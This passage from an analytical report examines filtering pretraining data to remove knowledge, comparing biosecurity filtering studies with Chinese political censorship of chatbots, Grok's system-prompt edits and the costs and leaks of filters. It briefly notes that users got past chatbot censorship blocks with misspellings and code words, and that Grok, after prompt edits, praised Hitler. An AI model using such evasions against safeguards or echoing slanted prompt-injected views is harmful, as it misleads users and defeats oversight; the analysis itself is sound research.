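A censor could reuse much of this method. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a small team can search hundreds of millions of documents cheaply. Many facts about the Tiananmen crackdown are as precise as facts about viruses. A model could hardly guess from general knowledge that a man carrying shopping bags stood in front of a column of tanks on 5 June 1989. A database restricted to approved users would also suit a censor, because it would do the same job as the internal reports that Chinese officials have long received on subjects newspapers cannot cover.

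Finding the documents would be harder, because the crackdown has no technical vocabulary like that of virology. A model can also learn a good deal from short mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A model might likewise learn about the killings from single sentences in memoirs and economic histories. O'Brien and colleagues filtered English web text, and they suspect that their classifier, trained only on English, misclassified translation exercises. A Chinese censor would have to filter text in at least English and both Chinese scripts.

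The crackdown is also a small subject, closer to the niche topics that Casper and colleagues consider unsuitable for filtering than to a whole science. A censor could copy the biology experiments more closely by removing all of modern Chinese politics, but the model would then be useless for discussing the country's government, including its achievements. A broad test such as MMLU would probably miss most of that damage, because few of its questions concern China.

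Filtering is a poor way to give a model political attitudes. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, removing criticism of the Communist Party would not reliably make a model's answers support the Party. The model could still criticize one-party rule using training text about East Germany, or apply general arguments for free elections to China.

Removing data also doesn't always give a government what it wants. A safety researcher is content with a model that has no knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, but a government that defends the 1989 crackdown needs a model that can recite its defence. A model trained without any text about the crackdown could not do that, and it might also fail to recognise when a user was referring to it. Rathi and Radford's model could learn to refuse questions full of unfamiliar medical words, but a coded phrase such as "May 35th" is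 made of ordinary ones.

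## The view that political control of a model works well enough for those who want it

A government that censors the news only needs most people to see the approved account first and look no further. By that standard, a model that deflects questions about the Tiananmen crackdown is a success even if a specialist can get the facts out of it, because few users will try. Most people who argue this are critics of censorship who think it is working.

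Research on the Chinese internet gives this view some support. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for getting past the national firewall. About half never activated it, and very few of the others used it to read foreign news. However, students whom the researchers encouraged to visit foreign news sites kept reading them afterwards, so their earlier lack of interest was partly habit.

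Imprecise controls can also be enough when a censor combines them. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to one sensitive question in ten, and a filter catches nine in ten of those answers. If the two fail independently, users get a forbidden answer to one sensitive question in a hundred. That rate might be far too high for someone trying to prevent a biological attack, since a single successful attack could be a disaster, but a censor can tolerate it.

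### What Chinese rules require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China's Authoritarian Value System* explains that the measures require AI-generated content to uphold "socialist core values", 12 values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods.

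In China, generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people have to file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, reports in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had filed by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in September and October. Another 955 apps that run on a filed model had registered with local offices.

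The Measures give engineers little guidance on what to build. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). A catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But officials use it to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard.

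The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern socialist core values and largely repeat the prohibitions in the Measures. The list does not mention 1989 or any other event, so companies have to work out which topics are off limits.

A company must check a sample of training data from each source, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must then filter all the remaining data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks. The Diplomat took the 5% limit in a 2024 version of the standard to mean that up to 5% of a model's training data may be harmful. The current standard is stricter than that, because the limit applies to each source before filtering, and the filtered data must pass further checks.

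| What the assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
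| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company must update the question banks every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with updates every week.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't rely on an output filter to pass and has a reason to change the weights. The standard suggests fine-tuning the model on safety examples and then testing it again.

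A model that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would also fail, unless the company had built it for an unrelated purpose. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. This gives companies a reason to favour narrative steering, which DeepSeek's R1 already used far more often than refusal before the standard took effect.

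It is less clear how strictly officials apply all this. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies also build their own question banks, so passing the test may reveal little about how a model handles topics they did not think of. On the other hand, Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the regulator asks for much more than the minimum, with 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party.

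The state also supplies approved text to train on. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus", and People's Daily Online's *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026) reports a June meeting of an alliance for such material. In September 2026 China's cybersecurity association released version 4.0 of a general Chinese internet corpus, which holds 120 gigabytes according to TMTPost's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026). Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, sees it as a way to improve how models work in Chinese and to keep suspect ideas out. As plain text, 120 gigabytes is about 40 billion Chinese characters. The fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, so a corpus of this size can supplement a developer's other data but not replace it.

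### Foreign adoption as evidence of success

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not kept Chinese models from competing with Western ones, as DeepSeek and other companies have shown. Many observers had expected that it would when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie in 2023. Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 of the main open-weight models, using downloads, adapted versions, market share and performance. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

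Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that people and companies downloaded Alibaba's models, including Qwen, more than 3 billion times in six months. The 2026 figures for Google and Meta were 418 million and 227 million. CBS News names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen.

These download counts may overstate the number of users, since an automated system can fetch the same model many times. The comparison also leaves out the leading closed American models, which nobody can download. Even so, such wide adoption is hard to reconcile with the claim that a "stability tax" is crippling Chinese AI.

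Adoption is much weaker evidence that the censorship influences anyone. A company that uses Qwen to sort customer complaints will rarely ask it about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, so the censorship doesn't deter the company or change what its customers think. Similarly, strong general performance shows that any damage from censorship is small enough for the models to compete, but not how large the damage is.

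In February 2025, The Diplomat called China's system of laws, standards and outside safety assessments "operational and effective" and suggested that the resulting models might appeal to other illiberal governments. Its main evidence was that DeepSeek did not discuss subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. This is good evidence of control over the chatbot, but it does not show what Chinese users believe after talking to it.

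### The "censor's toolkit"

Safety researchers may be making political control easier. In a position paper for ICML, a major machine learning conference, Ball and Hackemann argue that their field is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, but its methods work whoever chooses the values. The same training that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions will, with different examples, teach it to withhold a historical fact.

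The paper compares the controls available at three stages:

| Stage | What the censor needs access to | Computing needed | Ease of making changes | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | The pretraining process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The weights | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Controls while the model runs | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

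In post-training, the scores often come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. A censor could keep this procedure and collect preferences only from people who share the government's views. Some developers instead write a set of principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Ball and Hackemann think this makes political changes easier still, because the developer can edit the principles without collecting new preferences.

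The cheapest way to control a model is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see them. Editing it changes the model's answers immediately, without changing the weights.

Ball and Hackemann distinguish misuse from ordinary safety work by its purpose and effects, because both use the same techniques. They count control of a model as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users. Misuse matters more as people come to rely on chatbots for information. Ball and Hackemann cite a survey in six countries in which the share of respondents who used generative AI weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

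The paper shows that censors use these methods, but it does not measure how much alignment research has helped them. Several of its Chinese examples involve keyword lists and blocked outputs, which internet censors used long before chatbots.

Ball and Hackemann, who are alignment researchers themselves, give the best argument for continuing alignment research even though it can help censors. Without safeguards, criminals and terrorists could use models much more easily, and misaligned systems will do more harm as they act with less supervision. Governments can also censor AI in other ways, such as by banning foreign models, as China has done. Ending the research would therefore lose its safety benefits and leave censors with most of their power.

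They are less reassured by the law. Courts and constitutions in democracies can restrain a government, but in the United States the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model. They prefer independent audits of how companies train their models, standard tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that users can switch.

### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the next version of Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite*). xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. He also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for the training data, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but,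 in his view, true (Business Today, 2025, *Too much garbage*).

This would go much further than anything in the Chinese standard, which requires companies to remove forbidden material but not to rewrite the rest. There seems to be no public evidence that xAI carried it out. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia produced with Grok, but that doesn't show that it trained a model on the encyclopedia.

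The documented interventions were much simpler. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee edited Grok's system prompt to make it ignore sources that called Musk or Donald Trump spreaders of misinformation. xAI confirmed the edit but said it was unauthorised. Later shifts in Grok's politics, including its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, are also attributed to the system prompt by Ball and Hackemann. Some edits, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll.

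So an owner can quickly change what a chatbot tells its users, at almost no cost. But the change may also spread well beyond its target, and in Grok's case journalists soon noticed. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants users to accept the new answers without suspicion. These episodes are little help in judging whether retraining on a rewritten corpus would work better, because a system prompt doesn't change the model's knowledge.

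### Determined users and copies in other hands

Even a successful censor has to accept some leaks, since Ablove and colleagues got past every block with misspellings and code words. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which such tricks are "freedom insurance", like the software that gets people past national firewalls. China's standard is meant to limit these tricks by having services suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. But one determined user can pass an answer on to thousands of others, so controlling the chatbot still depends on censoring social media.

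The government has much less control over downloaded models. The standard covers companies that provide AI services to the public, and its rules on monitoring and suspending users can't be applied to someone who runs a model privately. Alibaba told Fortune that developers had made more than 300,000 adapted versions of its models. Interpretic AI added its own edited version of Qwen to these on 31 October 2026, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent check of the company's results by the next day.

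Many of the other versions probably keep Alibaba's restrictions, because a developer who wants a coding assistant has little reason to remove them. A company that offered an uncensored version to the public in China would itself become a service provider and would have to file and pass the same tests. The Chinese government therefore loses control mainly over copies abroad, where people can already read about 1989 in other sources.

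## What training-time filtering costs

A developer who removes a topic from the training data has to run a filter over all the text. The filter also removes some useful documents, and the model may get worse at neighbouring subjects. If the list of forbidden topics changes, the developer may have to train the model again. Someone also has to write the filtering rules and test whether they worked. Critics who call filtering expensive seldom say which of these five costs they mean. Ball and Hackemann, for example, rate the cost "very high", mostly because of retraining.

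### Running the filter

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about *Deep Ignorance* to work out the bill. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Their models had 6.86 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens:

6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

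The team measured a higher total of 3.14 × 10²² operations, mainly because it recalculated some results instead of storing them, to save memory. The version of the filter that used the most computation took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations to build and run, or 0.83% of the measured total. The team gives this figure for its classifier, but the figure also covers several other jobs. The shares in the last column come from dividing the team's numbers.

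| Job | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling web documents with a large language model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating extra example documents | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running the classifier on the pretraining text | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Running the classifier on the final-stage text | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

About two-thirds of the work went into preparing examples, which a developer could reuse for its next model. Running the classifier took about 0.25% as many operations as training did.

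Filtering needed less than 1% as many operations as training one model, but it used about 18% as much machine time, which is what developers pay for. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took 15,632 chip-hours.

The two measures differ because a chip can be in use without doing much arithmetic. Each chip performed about 558 trillion operations a second during training, but averaged at most about 25 trillion during the day and a half of filtering. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, and the team left it out of the operation count. The expensive chips may have sat idle during the search or while files loaded, and a small classifier may not have kept them busy. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the filtering run would have cost about $5,800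 and the training about $31,000. A developer who wanted to save money could probably narrow the gap between the two measures by running the keyword search on cheaper machines.

Filtering's share of the total computing should fall as models grow. The computing needed to filter depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed to train depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights. Training a model ten times as large on the same text would take ten times as much computing, but filtering the text would take no more.

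This holds only if the classifier is small. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best classifier in their trial, was too expensive to run on Anthropic's whole training set, so they used a much smaller model. In *Deep Ignorance*, training the 6.86-billion-weight model took about 57 billion operations per token. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so running a 70-billion-weight classifier on all the data would have taken about 140 billion operations per token, about two and a half times as much computing as the training itself.

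Small classifiers can be accurate enough to filter training data, at least for medicine. Rathi and Radford trained one with 65 million weights on educational web pages, and it recognised medical words slightly better than a general-purpose one six times its size. It is less clear whether a small classifier could recognise veiled political criticism, which often depends on irony or knowledge of recent events.

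### Losing useful text

The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million pretraining documents. A more lenient version, which removed a document only if a classifier also gave it at least a 50% chance of containing the target knowledge, removed about 3.9 million. By the classifier's estimate, then, nearly nine-tenths of the documents the keyword filter removed were probably harmless.

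Filtering made little difference to general test scores. The strongly filtered model's average score on four tests fell by half a point. The weakly filtered model's average rose by 1.8 points, but almost all of the rise came from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions alone also raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so the gain is probably not a real benefit of filtering. Without LAMBADA, both filtered models score within a point of the unfiltered one.

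Discarded text could matter more to developers who have plenty of computing power but too little text to train on. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested five common filters that remove foreign-language, repetitive or low-quality pages. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Small models learned more from the filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights learned more from the unfiltered sample after enough passes through it. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, presumably because related words still appeared together.

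They predict that training on all the text in an archive of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations, about 30 million times the computing used to train a *Deep Ignorance* model. Their filters removed at least half the text and did not target a topic, so the result is only weak direct evidence about a filter that removes 1% or 8%. It suggests, though, that discarding text becomes a greater disadvantage as computing grows faster than the supply of text.

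An average can also hide a loss that falls mainly on one group of people, as happened with earlier filters for toxic language. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large web dataset whose makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. This filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people, though many of those pages were inoffensive. In the same year, Johannes Welbl and colleagues found that models detoxified by data filtering and other methods became worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups.

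Marco Antonio Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier reported in 2025 that common filtering strategies still make vulnerable groups less visible in the data, though they also reduce harmful content. One response is to keep the subject and change the wording. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrite some unsafe web text in a safer form instead of only deleting it.

A keyword list about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would probably have a similarly uneven effect. Exiles and people in Hong Kong and Taiwan write about the crackdown far more freely than people in mainland China can, so the filter would remove more of their documents. The model would then train on less of their writing about every subject, including food, family and the economy.

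### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Glarou and Jaggi provide the clearest figures on how much filtering one subject harms knowledge of related ones. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of small models while preserving biology. They measured loss on the correct answers to test questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. The table shows how much loss rose in their largest models, which have 1.03 billion weights, compared with a model trained on all the data. The last column is the biology figure divided by the medicine figure.

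| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Biology damage relative to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 35% |
| Removing medical tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 33% |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 24% |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 14% |

Removing documents damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, and barely affected more distant subjects. In the three smaller model sizes, the damage to biology was 24% to 35% of the damage to medicine, with no sign that this share falls as models grow. When the researchers added active suppression, the share did fall with model size, from 26% in the smallest models to 14% in the largest.

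Some of this damage is unavoidable, because a biology exam includes questions about the human body. The filter was also broad, removing a fifth of the training text. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight loss in biology in their largest models, but more aggressive filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, made smaller models worse at everything. Chen and colleagues also found that filtering too aggressively for weapons knowledge mainly damaged harmless knowledge of chemistry and biology. They avoided a significant loss by choosing a milder setting, which left more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

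Anthropic later decided that this was a bad trade. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, explained that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. A larger effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and Wei was not convinced that the added safety would justify making the models much less useful to scientists. The company preferred external classifiers, which it can update when attackers find a new way around them.

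Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Wei's explanation for discussion, and Kyle O'Brien replied that it left out the evidence needed to judge it. O'Brien wanted to know how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, how much harmless knowledge the models had lost, and whether the company had run the broad version or extrapolated from simpler experiments. O'Brien wrote that in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. O'Brien also thought that a filtered model might be useful up to the first year of a doctorate, which would be enough for more than 99% of users, and that registered biologists could use an unfiltered one.

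Wei and O'Brien may both be right about the models they know. O'Brien's team tested small models on textbook questions. Wei was describing much stronger models that can search for information and reason about it, so Anthropic would have to remove more from the training data to make them unhelpful to an attacker. But Wei gave no figures, and O'Brien's objection that outsiders cannot check the conclusion is fair.

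Hacking may be even harder to separate from useful work than biology, since defenders have to find the same software flaws as attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes Moonshot's recent attempt to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says the model kept its general programming skills after the cuts to its hacking data. Constantin reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, compared with 90.5% without the cuts and 33% for the previous model. The company may have preserved programming skills largely by leaving most of the hacking ability in place. The new model also shares its base with the old one, so this was not a full trial of filtering before pretraining.

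For the Tiananmen crackdown, the related subject that corresponds to biology is the rest of modern Chinese history. If the ratio for medicine held there, a model that lost most of its knowledge of the crackdown would also become noticeably worse on Zhao Ziyang's career or the economic reforms of the 1980s. But the ratio could easily be lower, because medicine makes up much more of biology than one event does of a country's history.

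### Changing the list after training

Filtering works only on text that the model has not yet been trained on. If a government adds a subject to its list of banned subjects after pretraining, the developer can train a new model on data that excludes it or fine-tune the existing model to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* allows a rough comparison of the two. Its longest fine-tuning runs used 305 million tokens to try to restore the missing biology. A developer could use a run of the same size to teach a model to refuse questions on a subject or recite an official account, and would often need far fewer tokens.

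| Way of applying a new list | Tokens of training | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the text again and repeat the training | 550 billion | 18,512 |
| Fine-tune the existing model | 305 million | 34 |

Training a new model from scratch takes about 540 times as much machine time as fine-tuning an existing one. At $2 a chip-hour, training would cost about $37,000 and fine-tuning about $70. These estimates use the combined reported running times and ignore a small difference between the chips used.

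China's standard requires weekly keyword updates. Retraining this fairly small model after each one would take about 960,000 chip-hours a year. Filtering took a day and a half and training about five days, so each model would be ready just before the next list arrived. A leading model takes weeks or months to pretrain, so the list used to filter its data would always be out of date by the time training finished.

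The standard does not require developers to retrain a model when a keyword changes. They can cover new subjects with fine-tuning or an external filter until they next train a model from scratch, and then pay only for the extra filtering. New events are less of a problem because a finished model has not read about anything that happened after its training data was collected. Changes to the keyword list matter most when an old subject becomes sensitive. When Qin Gang was dismissed as foreign minister in 2023, existing models would already have been trained on years of ordinary news about him.

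Removing a topic from the filter list is much cheaper than adding one, because the developer can train the existing model on the text that was filtered out. A government could therefore lift a ban on a topic quickly, but to impose one by filtering, it would have to wait until the developer trains the next model.

### Writing the rules and passing the tests

O'Brien and colleagues reused the definition of dangerous biology from WMDP, whose datasets and tests had already cost more than $200,000 to develop. That money also covered chemistry and hacking, but it is over six times the estimated $31,000 for training one *Deep Ignorance* model. Deciding what to remove and checking the result can therefore cost a small developer more than the computing, though an expert-written test is a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

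Political rules are harder to write because the officials who judge the result may not explain what they want. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 *Financial Times* report on how Chinese companies dealt with this. The internet regulator had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others submit their models for review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politics and Xi Jinping. Companies also had to keep lists of sensitive keywords and questions, as they do under the current standard.

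An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said officials carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed its first test and received no clear explanation, so the staff asked people at other companies what to change. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, but the process took months.

The delay was probably a larger burden than the checking. For a text model, the current standard's minimum samples are 4,000 pieces of training data and 1,600 answers. At an assumed one minute each, one person could check all 5,600 items in about 93 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A months-long wait can leave a company selling a model that its competitors have already overtaken.

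The cap on refusals, already 5% in 2024, adds to the work. Despite the cap, some companies blocked every question about Xi, which is simple to do with a keyword. To answer such questions acceptably, a company needs approved answers and people who know the party line well enough to judge them.

The employee's account is anonymous and describes one company in 2024, before the current standard took effect. That standard's published pass marks may have made the process more predictable. Not all of this burden comes from filtering training data, since a company that relied on external filters would still need keywords, test questions and official approval. More than a thousand services have completed the filing process, so the burden has not kept companies out of the market. It is probably hardest on start-ups, which have fewer staff and less money to last them while they wait for approval.

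### Which costs are large, and for whom

Running a filter costs little for a developer that is about to train a new model anyway, and losing a few percent of the text seems to do little harm. The claim that filtering costs too much is therefore wrong for a well-defined technical topic chosen in advance, but it holds for a developer that wants to remove something from a finished model, because that requires training a new one. A censor whose list changes every week would have to retrain repeatedly, so it has good reason to prefer fine-tuning and external filters.

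The damage to neighbouring subjects mostly affects users, such as biologists or historians of China. Nobody has published a good measurement of it for a leading model. O'Brien said in the exchange about Anthropic that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size but lacked the computing power. Casper and colleagues ask whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. If they do, the filter would have to remove more harmless text as models improved.

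A company with enough computing power could find out by training pairs of models at several sizes, up to the size of its best one. Both models in a pair would train on the same data, except that one model's data would be filtered. The company would adjust the filter at each size so that all the filtered models were equally bad at the forbidden topic. It would then measure how much extra training each filtered model needed to match its partner on neighbouring subjects, using research tasks set by experts as well as exam questions. If the extra training stayed at a few percent as the models grew, filtering would take little extra computing even for the strongest models. If it rose steeply, Wei's judgement would be correct. To measure how political filtering affects related knowledge, researchers would need to repeat the test in both Chinese and English, with the 1989 crackdown as the forbidden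 topic and the rest of modern Chinese history as the neighbouring subject.

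## Whether filtered knowledge stays out of the model

A classifier can label almost every document correctly and still leave hundreds of forbidden ones in the training data. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 10,000 of which describe the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would miss 500 documents about the crackdown and flag about a million harmless ones, so less than 1% of the documents the developer threw away would be about the crackdown.

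This is a base-rate problem. When the target is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces far more false alarms than correct finds. For half of the discarded documents to be about the crackdown, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 10,500. The missed documents are also hard to find afterwards, because the developer would have to read about 200,000 documents that passed the filter to find one about the crackdown.

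### Choosing the threshold

A classifier scores each document, and the developer chooses the threshold for removal. Lowering the threshold removes more of the targeted text but also more harmless text. The middle row of this table shows the case above, and all three rows are invented.

| Setting | Target documents caught | Other documents flagged | Target documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
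|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 2,000 | about 100,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 500 | about 1 million |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 100 | about 10 million |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one removes 1,500 more target documents, along with 600 harmless documents for each of them. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes another 400 target documents, along with about 22,500 harmless documents for each.

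A developer can keep more harmless text by using two filters in a row, as *Deep Ignorance* did for part of its training data. Suppose a keyword search catches 98% of the target documents and 2% of the others, and the classifier then checks only the documents the search caught. If the two filters made errors independently, the developer would lose only 20,000 harmless documents but would miss 690 documents about the crackdown instead of 500. In practice, the developer would lose more harmless documents than that, because those that contain the keywords are also the ones the classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

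A filter's misses matter more for facts that appear in many documents. If a filter misses 5% of documents at random, a detail that appears in 10 documents has a 60% chance of disappearing completely, while a fact that appears in 1,000 survives in about 50. The best-known facts are therefore the hardest to remove, so filtering is better suited to a safety researcher's goal of removing obscure laboratory details than to a censor's goal of removing a famous event such as the Tiananmen Square protests. In practice, misses aren't random, because a classifier trained on news reports and histories will tend to miss jokes, code words and passing remarks.

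### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues report that their model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction in how far the score exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

Suppose the model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. A score of 33.7% would then mean that it knew about 116 answers in every 1,000, and a score of 30.8% that it knew about 77. The model would have known few of the answers even without the filter, and filtering would have removed about 39 in every 1,000, leaving two-thirds of what it knew.

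Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked like the best classifier in a trial on documents it had written itself, which the researchers used because they had no labelled ones. The harmless documents were Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to hazardous questions from a version of Sonnet without refusal training. The researchers scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of target documents it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet then did badly as a second check on real training data. The researchers suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the ones Sonnet wrote, and because classifiers learn what counts as harmful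 better from examples than from instructions.

F1 also depends heavily on how common the target documents are. The invented classifier above would score 0.97 in a trial with equal numbers of target and harmless documents, but only 0.02 on the full 100 million documents.

Chen and colleagues read some of the documents that their filter flagged and found that these contained the hazardous information they wanted to remove. This check can identify false alarms, but not hazardous documents that the filter missed. They did not test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge through further training or a prompt, and they recommend that others test this.

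### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical text by token. In one, the model still read the medical tokens, but training did not adjust its weights to predict them. In the other, they also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it. They compared token and document filters that removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filters consistently did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filters did.

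Replacing the tokens worked best, producing a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. To calculate this, Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models with different amounts of computing and measured how well each predicted medical articles. They then estimated that an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing used for their largest filtered model to predict the articles equally well.

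Prediction improves slowly as computing grows, so the 7,000-fold figure does not mean that the filtered model knew one seven-thousandth as much medicine. If ten times the computing lowered loss by 11%, for example, a 7,000-fold cut in computing would raise loss by about 56%, and the 30-fold slowdown from removing whole documents would raise it by about 19%. The 7,000-fold figure is also less certain than it looks, because it probably relies on extending a trend beyond the models the researchers trained. Under the rule they used to match a model's size to its computing, an unfiltered model as bad at medicine as the filtered one would have about 20 million weights, and the smallest model they describe has 61 million.

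Using a simple readout of the filtered models' inner layers, Rathi and Radford could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as with an unfiltered model. But the readout was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model seems to detect that a question is medical but to contain little information about which kind of medicine it concerns.

### How much imperfect labels matter

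Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes. To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though each further error did less harm. A developer with a good classifier therefore still has a lot to gain from improving it.

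A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, larger models trained this way came closer to the researchers' aim, though the filtering made models somewhat worse at every subject.

Labels can also be fairly crude. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and applied each label to every token inside, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. They also trained a classifier on the decisions of a much weaker one, and it outperformed the weaker one at the token level but not at the document level. Crude labels could help a censor who has banned essays but nobody to mark the offending phrases. Medical vocabulary is distinctive, though, and it would be harder for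 a token classifier to mark the forbidden part of a sentence such as "Nobody talks about that spring."

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model.

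### Leaks in models that stop at a certain year

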